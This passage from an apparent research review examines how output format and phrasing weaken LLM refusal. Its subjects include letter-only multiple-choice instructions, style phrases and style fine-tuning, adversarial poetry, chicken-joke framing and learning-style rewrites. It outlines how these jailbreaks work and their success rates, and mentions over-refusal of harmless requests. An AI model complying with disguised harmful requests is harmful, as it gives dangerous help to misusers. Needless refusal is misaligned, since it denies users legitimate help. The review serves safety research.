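Some of the rise may also occur because token probabilities must add up to 1. Lowering the scores of the letters makes every other token more probable, including "I", even if nothing inside the model has moved towards refusal. The random heads do not control for this, because they were not chosen for promoting letters. A stronger test would check whether disabling the letter-promoting heads also increases similarity to the refusal direction, or makes the model write complete refusals.

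The disabled heads were in roughly layers 24 to 31, well after the letter's probability had jumped in layers 15 to 18. Disabling them therefore probably weakened the expression of a choice the model had already made. It does not directly test whether making that choice early prevents refusal.

The result did not replicate in Qwen, where the intervention had little effect on the letter and the refusal token's probability stayed near zero. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) offers a possible reason. Probes trained on school science questions showed that Qwen3-8B represents its chosen option soon after reading the last option, and attaches a letter to that choice later. Disabling a few heads near the end might leave other ways for the choice to reach the output, but neither study tested this.

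Epifantsev and colleagues also write that refusal did not return "under the letter-forcing system prompt". They do not make clear whether this was a further test on Llama. If it was, the causal result would be even narrower.

### The options or the instruction?

The most useful experiment varied which parts of a multiple-choice prompt were included. It used 154 questions that Llama mostly refused when open-ended but answered correctly in multiple choice. Every prompt contained the question and its four labelled options. Some also said that exactly one option was correct, and some included both that sentence and an instruction to reply with only a letter.

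| Prompt | Probability of refusal token |
|---|---|
| Question and options | about 0.5 |
| With a sentence about choosing one option | 0.34–0.52 |
| With that sentence and the letter-only instruction | about 0.05 |

The letter-only instruction also raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. It worked equally well in the system message and the user's message, and three wordings gave similar results. Qwen also committed to a letter only when given the instruction, although that test covered just 40 questions.

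Listing the options therefore did not remove refusal. It may have made refusal somewhat less frequent, since Llama had refused these questions in at least 60% of open-ended attempts. The large drop in refusal came with the instruction to answer with one letter.

This fits the competing-objectives explanation from 2023. Wei and colleagues used rules that excluded the usual language of refusal. An instruction to write only one letter excludes it completely, so the model must either disobey the format or answer the question.

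An instruction to answer an open-ended question in one word might suppress refusal as well as an instruction to answer with one letter, but the researchers did not test this. They also did not test the letter-only instruction without the sentence about choosing. The finding cannot fully explain the results from Chen and colleagues, whose most successful format asked for an explanation and so left plenty of room to refuse.

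### One token as a measure of refusal

Both the decomposition and the test of attention heads use a single token to represent refusal. In the open-ended replies, "I" opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. For Qwen, the chosen tokens opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies.

Refusals were rare, particularly in Qwen, so these figures can look better than they are. The counts imply that about 87% of Llama's replies beginning with "I" were refusals, compared with about 60% of Qwen's replies beginning with "I" or "As".

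The check also covered only open-ended questions. Without the letter-only instruction, a reply to a multiple-choice question could begin with "I" and go on to choose an option. Some of the drop from 0.5 to 0.05 could therefore reflect fewer full sentences rather than fewer refusals. This is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because Llama usually refused these questions when they were open-ended. Reading complete replies in each condition would show how much of the drop came from fewer refusals.

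### What a multiple-choice safety score measures

A high WMDP score shows that a model can pick out correct answers about hazardous subjects, but not that it would give the same information to someone who asked for it. When Li and colleagues introduced the test, they wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge needed for misuse, but that one with a high score is not necessarily unsafe.

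Removing Llama's refusal direction hardly changed its choice of letters, so a developer could also badly damage a model's refusal training and see almost no change in its WMDP score. A method that lowers the score may have removed knowledge, but the lower score does not show that the model has become better at refusing.

Larger models also rarely refuse WMDP questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other three models refused none. The report does not include open-ended versions of the questions for comparison, so its results don't show how much of the compliance comes from the format.

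Few refusals are an advantage in a test of knowledge, because a refusal hides what the model knows. Some developers measure knowledge and refusal separately. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists WMDP accuracies of 90.0% for biology, 85.3% for chemistry and 90.1% for cybersecurity, measured without the safeguards of the released product. In separate refusal tests, the model refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise warns that the chemistry questions do not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation.

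WMDP is also an imperfect test of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. It set aside 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models could guess the answers from the options alone.

Tests that ask a model to pick the safe response can err in the other direction, as the *SG-Bench* results suggested. *Fake Alignment* (2023) also found that all the models did almost perfectly on open-ended safety questions, but some did poorly on multiple-choice ones.

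Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice scores. Removing the options from WMDP would not make it a good refusal test, because Llama answered about 90% of the open-ended questions and Qwen almost 99%, and many of those answers may have been acceptable. A good test needs requests that a model should clearly refuse, and harmless ones on the same subjects to detect over-refusal.

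## Requests for a list, a poem or another output style

A request for a list or a poem leaves a model more room to refuse than an instruction to answer with one letter. It can still weaken refusal, especially after someone has fine-tuned the model on harmless examples in that style. The evidence is stronger for fine-tuned models than for models as their developers released them. In the experiments below, only the requested output is a list or a poem. A later section covers requests written in verse.

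### Removing the style phrase

*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) splits requests into a style phrase and a core. In "create a list of healthy snacks", the style phrase is "create a list of" and the core is "healthy snacks". The researchers took harmful requests from seven benchmarks, including AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and had GPT-4o cut each one down to its core using only words from the original. A second model checked the cores by judging whether one text follows from another. After the researchers dropped requests that GPT-4o had left unchanged, 2,134 remained. They sent the original and shortened versions to 36 open models, and GPT-4o judged the responses.

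The attack success rate was higher with the style phrase on 32 of the 36 models. It rose most in the Mistral family, followed by OLMo and Qwen. It rose less in the Gemma and Llama families, and some of those models complied less often when the phrase was present. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the rise. Two other judges, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, gave similar results.

Xiao and colleagues then looked at attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. For each model, they subtracted the average attention to the tokens of the core from the average attention to the tokens of the style phrase. Models with relatively more attention on the style phrase tended to show a larger rise, with a rank correlation of 0.456. In an earlier version of the study, with 32 models, the correlation was 0.571.

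This correlation is moderate and rests on only five families of related models. The Mistral models were high on both measures, so other differences between them and the rest could explain part of it. On MedSafetyBench, a collection of harmful medical requests, 30 of the 32 models in the earlier version also complied more often when the request included the style phrase, even though average attention to the two parts was almost equal.

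The success rate tended to rise slightly more with longer style phrases, but length accounted for less than 2% of the variation between requests. The phrases that raised the success rate also shared more word pairs with the data used to train OLMo to follow instructions. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that familiar phrases lead models to comply with harmful requests.

### Did the style phrase contain the request?

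The comparison has a serious weakness, because removing a style phrase can also remove the request. "Healthy snacks", for example, is a topic and not a request. A model that receives only a noun phrase about something harmful might define it or ask what the user wants, and the judge would count either reply as safe. Adding "create a list of" would then raise the success rate by turning the topic into a request. Phrases that turn topics into requests are common in instruction data, so the overlap with OLMo's training data fits this explanation too.

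Many of the cores were commands, though, including six of the seven examples in the paper's appendix. The command was often for something other than what the user had requested. A question about how to kill a person became a command to kill one, which a chatbot could not carry out. A request for a medical testing protocol became a command to run the test. In both cases, the removed words specified the help the user wanted.

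Experiments by Klerings and colleagues suggest that turning a question into a command may also make refusal more likely by itself. Some of the rise that Xiao and colleagues attribute to style could therefore come from the change in grammar. Finding the rise on 32 models does not rule this out, because every model received the same pairs of requests.

### Adding six styles to the same requests

An experiment in the paper's appendix gives a partial answer. The researchers prepared 50 harmful cores by hand, added each of six style phrases to them, and tested the resulting prompts on all 36 models. The table shows the average change in attack success rate compared with the core alone.

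| Requested style | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| List | +1.5 |
| Code function | +3.5 |
| Legal document | +5.1 |
| Poem | +10.2 |
| News story | +13.4 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 |

The baseline is still the bare core, so the objection applies to each row on its own. It applies much less to the differences between rows, because all six phrases turn the core into a request for some kind of output. Asking for a list added only 1.5 points, while Shakespearean English added 28.7 and raised the rate on 31 of the 36 models. If completing the request were enough to weaken refusal, asking for a list should have worked about as well as the other styles.

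The choice of style seems to matter, but most styles had modest effects. Asking for a legal document raised the success rate on only 16 models. The small effect of asking for a list makes it doubtful that list phrases explain much of the rise in the main experiment.

The six phrases still differ in more than style. A news story about a crime can be harmful as propaganda without explaining how to commit the crime, and a poem may leave out practical detail. The request for Shakespearean English is the clearest example of changing only the style, because it changes the language of the answer without specifying the type of text. A control that asked for an ordinary explanation in modern English would have made the comparison clearer.

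The kind of output requested can matter more than how the request is phrased. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) altered each of 131 harmful prompts that GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 had refused in 25 ways, such as adding a role or a hypothetical. Both models still refused about 95% of the time, and the type of alteration had little effect. GPT-4o gave at least partial help with 16.0% of the altered requests for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, and GPT-4.1 with 24.0%, but neither helped with any altered request for malware code. The study was small and exploratory, and the outputs also differed in potential harm, since a ransom note does less damage than working malware.

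### Fine-tuning on lists and poems

Companies and individual users often fine-tune a released model to write in a particular style. In a second experiment, Xiao and colleagues tested whether this weakens refusal even when the training examples are harmless. They took 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public training set, and removed their style phrases. They made other versions by adding a phrase that asked for a list or a poem at the beginning or the end. GPT-4o wrote a reply to every version. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each set and tested it on the 2,134 harmful requests in each style.

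This design holds the subject matter constant and varies the style. All the fine-tuned models complied with more harmful requests than before. Training on instructions in their original, varied wording raised compliance least, and training on lists raised it most overall, even for requests in other styles. For both lists and poems, compliance rose sharply when the harmful request asked for the same style as the training examples. This effect became prominent after the first checkpoint, when the model had seen only about 400 examples. Placing the phrase that asks for the style at the beginning or the end made little difference.

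The study later repeated the fine-tuning with 10,000 examples per style and three models. The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate when harmful requests asked for the style used in training.

| Style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code function | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

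Poems greatly increased compliance on every model, but the effects of the other styles varied. Compliance probably fell for Qwen2.5-3B on Shakespearean English because it started high. One of the defences described below lowered that starting rate by 50.5 points, so the model must have complied with at least half of these requests before any fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on one style sometimes also raised the success rate of harmful requests that didn't ask for that style. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on news stories, the success rate for the original harmful requests rose by 0.8 points, while two other judges found rises of about 40 points for requests that asked for a news story. Fine-tuning on legal documents raised the rate for the original requests by 52.3 points. This suggests that training on news stories created a weakness tied to that style, while training on legal documents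 caused a general loss of refusal.

### Words or meaning?

The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to comply when asked for a list, and the exact phrase that began the training prompts, "Create a list", matters less. Xiao and colleagues compared harmful requests that asked for a list in different words with others that shared the training prompts' opening words but did not ask for a list. The paraphrased requests still succeeded considerably more often than before fine-tuning. Sharing only the opening words had a much smaller effect.

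The replies may also contribute, because the styled training examples contained lists and poems as well as requests for them. In an earlier study, *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) showed how harmful this can be. They searched harmless training data for examples whose internal representations in Llama 2 7B most resembled those of ten harmful requests with harmful answers. Fine-tuning on 100 such examples from Alpaca raised the attack success rate from zero to 71.0%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples and 65.8% for 100 openly harmful ones.

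Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics. Harmful instructions also often come as numbered steps, which may be why training on harmless lists makes a model more likely to produce them. The weakness did not depend on asking for a list, since He and colleagues tested the model on ordinary AdvBench requests. This agrees with the broad rise that Xiao and colleagues found after list-style training.

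Harmless fine-tuning does not seem to stop models recognising harm. *DataShield* (2026) compared activations for harmful prompts before and after this kind of training. Harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate, and the score for harmfulness rose slightly. The score for compliance also rose, which suggests that the model became more willing to answer even though it still detected the harm.

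### Accidental links in developers' own training

Developers train models on many collections of data, each with its own typical wording, so similar links can form before a model's release. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for prompts that trigger the wrong kind of behaviour in a model. They found, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless request to write a PHP function, apparently because the names in the code referred to invoices and vouchers, and that GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate educational question about the Holocaust.

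All 75 final prompts from the search for wrong refusals caused them on four commercial models, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% did on Claude Opus 4.5. These figures do not show how often the models refuse harmless requests in normal use, because the program kept the prompts that produced the worst failures. Still, the failures usually persisted after small changes in wording, so they were not isolated accidents. For Tülu 3, whose training data is public, Murray and colleagues traced many of them to specific patterns in that data. They did not test whether an output style makes these newer models comply with harmful requests.

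### Mixing in plain examples

In the experiment with 1,000 instructions, Xiao and colleagues also replaced some of the styled examples with plain versions of the same instructions. As the share of plain examples grew, the extra vulnerability to harmful requests in the trained style largely disappeared. But the model also improved less at writing in that style, the skill the training was meant to teach.

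Training on an equal mixture of the four styles in the table above raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate by 19.7 points, compared with an average of 29.2 points for training on one style at a time. On Gemma 3 12B, the mixture raised the rate by 15.1 points, slightly more than the 13.7 points for single styles.

Mixing other data into the training set can also hide a problem from ordinary tests. Training on insecure code alone can make a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were harmful or hostile in a standard test, but 22.3% were when the prompt required the answer to be formatted as a Python string, a format that resembled the code examples.

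The insecure code was harmful training data, so this result does not directly apply to harmless lists. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also found that changing the format of such data, but not the content, could greatly change how strongly a model learned the bad behaviour. Xiao and colleagues tested their mixtures in the trained style, where a hidden weakness should have appeared. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only on plain requests could easily miss such a weakness.

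### SafeStyle

Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy called SafeStyle, which adds 50 harmful requests with refusals to the 10,000 fine-tuning examples. The developer takes the requests from an existing safety collection and rewrites them to ask for the same style as the rest of the data. For example, a model being fine-tuned to write poems is also trained to refuse 50 harmful requests for poems. Like the mixed-grammar training that Klerings and colleagues tested, SafeStyle provides refusal examples in the forms where refusal would otherwise fail.

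The researchers compared SafeStyle with five other defences:

- *Vanilla* adds safety examples in their original, varied wording.
- *PTST* leaves training unchanged and adds a system message about safety when people use the model.
- *SPPFT* freezes the layers thought to matter most for safety.
- *Constrained* limits how much training can change the first few tokens of a reply.
- *Paraphrase* rewrites safety examples to imitate the fine-tuning data.

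The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first four columns give the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, for requests in the trained style. The last column gives the gain in quality on harmless list requests, measured by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's reply to a reference reply.

| Defence | List | Poem | Shakespearean | Code | List quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
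| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +13.2 | +36.0 | +8.6 |
| Vanilla | −3.2 | +16.6 | −6.9 | −1.7 | +7.8 |
| PTST | +2.0 | +11.2 | −26.8 | −4.0 | +2.9 |
| SPPFT | +15.5 | +25.3 | −13.6 | +24.9 | +4.1 |
| Constrained | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +2.9 |
| Paraphrase | −2.2 | +22.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | +8.4 |
| SafeStyle | −3.6 | −1.5 | −34.0 | −8.4 | +7.0 |

SafeStyle was the safest method for all four styles on this model, and it kept most of the gain in quality. Matching the style of the safety examples to the training data mattered most for poems and Shakespearean English. For lists, ordinary safety examples did almost as well, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on lists may gain little from rewriting the safety examples as lists.

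The paper correctly describes SafeStyle as the only method that fully preserved safety after training on poems, but the constrained method came very close, raising the success rate by at most 0.6 points on the three models. The constrained method's main drawback on Llama was that the model learned less of the desired style. It also failed badly in one case. When Gemma 3 12B was trained on Shakespearean English, the success rate rose by 26.7 points with this method, compared with 16.0 points with no defence.

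The ICLR 2026 version of Xiao and colleagues' paper also reports that SafeStyle outperformed the other defences on two real-world training sets. SafeStyle also gives some protection in styles absent from training, but its advantage there is very small. After fine-tuning on news stories, the average attack success rate across six styles fell by 1.6 points with SafeStyle and by 1.0 with ordinary safety examples.

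SafeStyle requires the developer to know which styles the fine-tuning data contains. This was easy in these experiments because each style was a fixed phrase, but real data can contain subtler, unlabelled styles, which Xiao and colleagues did not test. They measured quality on ordinary instructions, which would reveal little about over-refusal. Fifty examples in 10,000 is a much smaller share than the 2% of refusals that doubled over-refusal in the past-tense experiment, so any increase may be small. Asking the fine-tuned model for harmless poems and lists on sensitive subjects would test this directly.

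## Requests written as verse, jokes or study questions

A harmful request can be written as a poem, placed inside a joke or recast as a student's question. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, all three made many models much more likely to comply. The joke keeps every word of the original request, the poem replaces many of them with imagery, and the study question may change what is requested.

### Twenty hand-written poems

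Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 poems in English and Italian. Each contained a harmful request about hacking, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction or AI systems escaping control. The poems described a short scene in metaphor and ended with one explicit instruction. The researchers sent each poem once to 25 models from nine developers and got harmful answers 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with all 20 poems and GPT-5 nano with none.

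The 62% does not show how much the verse contributed, because the paper gives no results for the same 20 requests in prose. The researchers also call the poems the "Top 20", so they may have chosen the most successful from a larger set. If they did, the rate is too high because some of those poems probably succeeded partly by chance, just as the worst of several grammatical forms looks worse than it is.

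### A benchmark converted into verse

A larger experiment compared verse with a prose baseline. It used 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of harm. DeepSeek-R1 converted each request into verse, using five of the hand-written poems as style examples. Every model received each version once, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference in results between verse and prose.

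The table shows attack success rates in percent. The prose column is the baseline only for the converted requests. The averages for the hand-written poems come from the results for each model.

| Developer | Models | Hand-written poems | Benchmark, prose | Benchmark, verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 91.7 | 9.9 | 72.0 |
| Google | 3 | 88.3 | 8.9 | 65.8 |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 86.7 | 21.9 | 70.7 |
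| Qwen | 2 | 80.0 | 6.3 | 62.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 75.0 | 6.1 | 52.2 |
| Meta | 2 | 70.0 | 8.3 | 46.5 |
| xAI | 2 | 40.0 | 11.9 | 35.0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 30.0 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| All | 25 | 62.0 | 8.1 | 43.1 |

Verse raised the average compliance rate about fivefold. The abstract's "up to 18 times" fits a single model, Qwen3 Max, whose rate rose from 2.9% to 55.4%. "Universal" in the title is too strong, since the rise was only 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models and 7 for OpenAI's, and Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less often with verse (0.6%) than with prose (2.3%). Compliance did rise in every category of harm, though, with increases ranging from 25 points for sexual content to 45 for privacy violations.

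### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models refused requests written as poems more often than larger models from the same developer. They suggest that small models may fail to decode the metaphors, or may refuse when an input is strange.

The pattern holds for GPT-5, where the success rate for converted requests rose from 1.5% on the nano version to 3.7% on mini and 6.1% on the full model, but it does not hold elsewhere. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with 23.3% of the converted requests, while the larger gpt-oss-120b complied with 8.9%. Qwen3-32B was more vulnerable than Qwen3 Max to the converted requests but less vulnerable to the hand-written poems. The three Gemini 2.5 models were within two points of each other on the converted requests. A model's developer predicts the result far better than its size does, probably because safety training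 differs between developers.

### What the conversion changed

The researchers withheld the poems for safety reasons. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a post on his security blog, that they should release their data. Without the poems, outsiders cannot check how well the poems preserved the original requests. The researchers checked that each poem stayed in the same category of harm as the original and discarded fewer than 1%, but a poem in the same category can still contain a different request.

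*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, Icaro Lab, also used DeepSeek-R1 to turn AILuminate requests into 1,200 poems, and it includes the instruction given to the model. DeepSeek-R1 had to mask the original request, draw out the harm in it and ask for practical guidance. Each poem also had to state that the answer should not rhyme.

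The 2025 paper describes its own instruction as a faithful conversion that added no further obfuscation, so the two instructions may not be identical. If they were similar, the poems changed more than style, because a benchmark request that did not originally ask for practical guidance would have asked for it after conversion. The missing control is a set of prose rewrites made under the same instruction, which would disguise the request and ask for guidance without verse.

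### Rhyme or vocabulary?

Sorokoletova and colleagues tested the poems on Qwen3-14B, where the success rate was 10.4% for prose and 46.9% for verse. They also added and removed poetic devices in samples of 30 pairs. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful poems into refusals. Adding rhyme to 30 refused prose requests made 7 succeed, but in those 7 cases the researchers had to replace openly harmful words with synonyms to make the lines rhyme.

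They therefore tested vocabulary directly. Putting the harmful terms back into the poems and taking them out of the prose changed the outcomes, while swapping more neutral words did not. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's suggestion that telltale words help trigger refusal. Adding or removing purely figurative language made no difference in the published example. The samples are small. The researchers conclude that unusual features accumulate and that no single device is responsible.

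Length may contribute too. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and the experiments on persuasion showed that filler can change which instructions a model follows. Comparing the poems with prose of equal length would have tested this.

Verse made almost no difference in a smaller set of 20 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand. Qwen3-14B gave harmful answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions. These pairs covered the same four areas of risk as the 20 hand-written poems from 2025 and may include them. One model and 20 pairs are too little evidence to overturn the result from the larger set, but the difference between the two results shows why the hand-written poems needed to be compared with prose versions.

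The team also examined the model's attention patterns. A simple classifier could use them to tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but within either format it predicted whether the answer would be harmful with only about 66% accuracy. The model evidently processes poems differently, but that difference is little help in predicting which poems will get a harmful answer. The signal that determines refusal may lie outside attention, which is only one part of the model.

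### Later tests from the same laboratory

Icaro Lab has since extended the work to stories. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid harmful procedures in 40 cyberpunk stories and asked 26 models to analyse the plots. They report that the attack succeeded 71.3% of the time, with no clear effect of model size. That figure probably covers only the ten most successful stories, because the breakdown by type of risk is limited to those ten and gives the same overall rate. Since the stories already contained the harmful procedures, some answers may have mostly repeated what the user had supplied, as with the harmful multiple-choice options.

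In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rewrote AILuminate requests in five ways, for example as a theological debate or a stream-of-consciousness memoir. The original requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones 55.1%. Rates ranged from 9.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% on Gemini 3 Flash.

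This is good evidence that elaborate literary disguises still worked on many models in spring 2026. None of the five rewrites was a poem, so it does not test verse. Each rewrite also gave the model an extra task, such as reconstructing a hidden meaning and presenting it as a modern protocol. All these studies come from one laboratory, so they do not independently replicate the poetry result.

### A joke around an unchanged request

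Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Bypassing Safety Guardrails in LLMs Using Humor*, kept the harmful request word for word and put it inside a joking message. The message presented the request as coming from a man, a chicken, a goat or the user, and asked for help that was funny but accurate. It also included laughter and asked the model to whisper its answer. The tests ran requests from JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HEx-PHI on four open models.

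The joking version succeeded more often than the plain request in 42 of 48 comparisons across all models, collections and characters. Each comparison used only one version of the joke. The next table shows success rates in percent on the 520 AdvBench requests.

| Version | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2.7 | 2.5 | 21.7 | 0.2 |
| Joking, from the user | 1.9 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 18.7 |
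| Joking, from a chicken | 6.0 | 31.7 | 41.5 | 56.5 |
| Chicken, laughter and whispering removed | 4.2 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Chicken, with an extra joke | 4.4 | 22.7 | 38.3 | 52.7 |
| Chicken, after a knock-knock joke | 1.4 | 24.8 | 9.0 | 41.0 |

The largest effect was on Gemma 3 27B, which complied with one of 520 plain requests but more than half of the requests from a chicken. Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

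Cisneros-Velarde removed the laughter and whispering to test whether humour mattered, and the effect almost disappeared on three of the models. However, the paper's list of removed phrases doesn't include the instruction to help humorously. If that instruction stayed, asking for a funny answer had little effect by itself, and the effect depended on the laughter, the whispering or both, which the experiment doesn't separate.

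More humour usually made the method less effective. An extra joke in the same message raised the success rate in only 9 of 84 comparisons, and a three-message knock-knock joke did so in 4 of 84. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that too much humour distracts the model from the request. However, the extra joke lowered the success rate on Gemma by only four points, and the knock-knock version also changed the number of messages, so its larger drops may have another cause.

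### Requests recast as study questions

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*, made harmful requests sound like a learner's questions. Their method, called HILL, has four steps:

1. Identify the main concept in the request.
2. Turn the command into a question about that concept.
3. Ask for detail, such as a worked example.
4. Optionally, add a sign that the question is hypothetical.

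Gemini rewrote 50 AdvBench requests in this way, and people reviewed the rewrites. The researchers sent each rewrite once to each of 22 models. For comparison, they used the plain requests and the persuasive prompts released by Zeng and colleagues. The table shows success rates in percent, and the averages cover all 22 models.

| Model | Plain | Persuasion | Study question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 84 | 92 |
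| o3 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 62 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 74 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 80 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 50 | 54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80 | 84 | 94 |
| Average of 22 models | 12.1 | 69.4 | 75.0 |

Study questions worked slightly better than persuasion and were shorter, averaging 25 words against 81. The rewrites usually opened by mentioning academic curiosity, and curiosity was one of the more successful tones in Panda and Rai's experiment. But other openings worked about as well, and some rewrites needed none. The change from a command to a question probably mattered more than the expression of curiosity, as it did in the grammar experiments.

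Paraphrasing the prompt was a poor defence here, changing the attack's success rate by −12 to +10 points across nine models. A study question has no strong emotion or role-play for a paraphrase to remove. Telling the model to put safety before helpfulness worked much better. It reduced the attack's success rate on Claude from 98% to 20%, but Claude also answered fewer harmless requests.

The count of successes is crude because a reply counted as a success unless it contained one of 37 refusal phrases, most of which were checked only in the first 150 characters. A GPT-5 judge gave similar or higher success rates on five models, but it accepted any restricted or harmful content related to the original goal, which is a much lower standard than carrying out the request. GPT-4 rated the practical usefulness of successful answers from 12 models at 1.38 out of 2 on average, so many had real content.

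The same crude check affects the results for the harmless comparison requests, which Luo and colleagues made by negating the original requests or changing a noun, for example to ask about a bomb-shaped cake. Nine models apparently refused these more often than the harmful study questions. GPT-4o answered 64% of the harmless requests and 92% of the study questions. This is consistent with models refusing because of alarming words. But the list of refusal phrases included "illegal" and "unethical", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about avoiding a crime, so some answers may have been miscounted as refusals.

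### How much of the request survives?

The evidence that the harmful request itself stayed the same is strongest for the joke, because Cisneros-Velarde did not edit the request. But the message around it added a character, secrecy and a demand for accuracy. On Gemma, a request attributed to a chicken succeeded three times as often as one from the user, although both versions were humorous. An absurd character may make the request look like fiction. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of humour. Compliance is still a failure, because working instructions would be just as dangerous in either case.

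Verse changes the wording much more, and it may work because it removes openly harmful words. If so, the result is strong evidence that refusal depends on vocabulary but weak evidence about the effect of poetry itself. Turning a request into a poem can also lose part of its meaning, but enough must have survived if the model's answer gives the dangerous help that the prose version asked for.

Rewriting a request as a study question carries the greatest risk of changing what is requested. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a guide to distributing counterfeit goods becomes a question about how fakes differ from genuine products and how counterfeiters copy security features. An answer might help a counterfeiter, but it might also help a customs officer or a buyer, and it need not cover distribution. Luo and colleagues checked the rewrites for intent but acknowledge that changes in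 meaning can still distort success rates. Their 75% success rate therefore includes both failures to refuse and answers to questions that a model could reasonably accept.

### Reading a figurative answer

When an answer is figurative, a judge may miss usable instructions inside a story or count a vague metaphor as harmful because the subject sounds dangerous. Bisconti and colleagues listed a general, metaphorical description of a process as an example of a safe answer.

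Three open models judged the answers by majority vote, and people settled unclear cases. All three judges were also among the 25 models under test. Five people provided 2,100 labels for 600 of the answers, and the paper reports that they agreed strongly with the judges but gives no figure. It says that model judges tend to flag too many answers as harmful, yet concludes that its success rates are probably a lower bound. Overflagging would make the rates too high. It is unlikely to explain the whole rise from prose to poems, because the judges would have had to wrongly flag about a third of all answers to the poems while making few such errors on prose.

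The judging instructions in the humanities benchmark made false successes more likely. Judges had to mark uncertain cases as unsafe, and the published version of the instructions included only the answer, so they could not compare it with the original request.

Other evidence suggests that judges miss harm in some restyled answers. Of the restylings Eiras and colleagues tested, retelling answers as stories made judges miss the most harm, although it hardly changed a human annotator's labels. Turning the answers into bullet points slightly improved the judges' accuracy. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, all seven judges missed most of the unsafe answers written as acrostics, in which the first letters of the lines spell out a message. If the model answered verse requests in verse, such errors would make those requests look safer than they are. The instruction against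 rhyming answers was probably meant to prevent this.

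## Tests of many wordings together, and cases where refusal held

Studies of a single change of wording are hard to compare because each uses its own requests, models and judge. Several benchmarks apply many changes of wording to the same requests. In these tests, models often still refused, and some changes made them safer. However, some models appeared safe only because they had not understood the reworded request.

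### Twenty rewordings in 2024

*SORRY-Bench* was an early test of this kind. It contains 440 requests, ten on each of 44 topics, from fraud and harassment to legal advice. Xie and colleagues reworded every request in 20 ways and sent each version once to eight models. The table shows the percentage of plain requests that four of the models complied with, and the change in percentage points under four of the rewordings.

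| Model | Plain | Question | Technical terms | Logical appeal | Morse code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | +2 | +19 | +60 | −20 |
| Llama-3 70B | 35 | −1 | +10 | +43 | −35 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | −1 | +17 | +67 | −18 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | −13 | +16 | +13 | −65 |

Persuasion had the largest effect. None of the five persuasion techniques lowered compliance on any of the eight models, and GPT-4o complied with at least 82% of the requests under each technique. Slang, dialect and misspellings mostly changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points.

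Turning a command into a question made six of the eight models slightly less compliant. Klerings and colleagues later found the opposite, even with a single answer per request, so the effect evidently depends on the models and requests tested.

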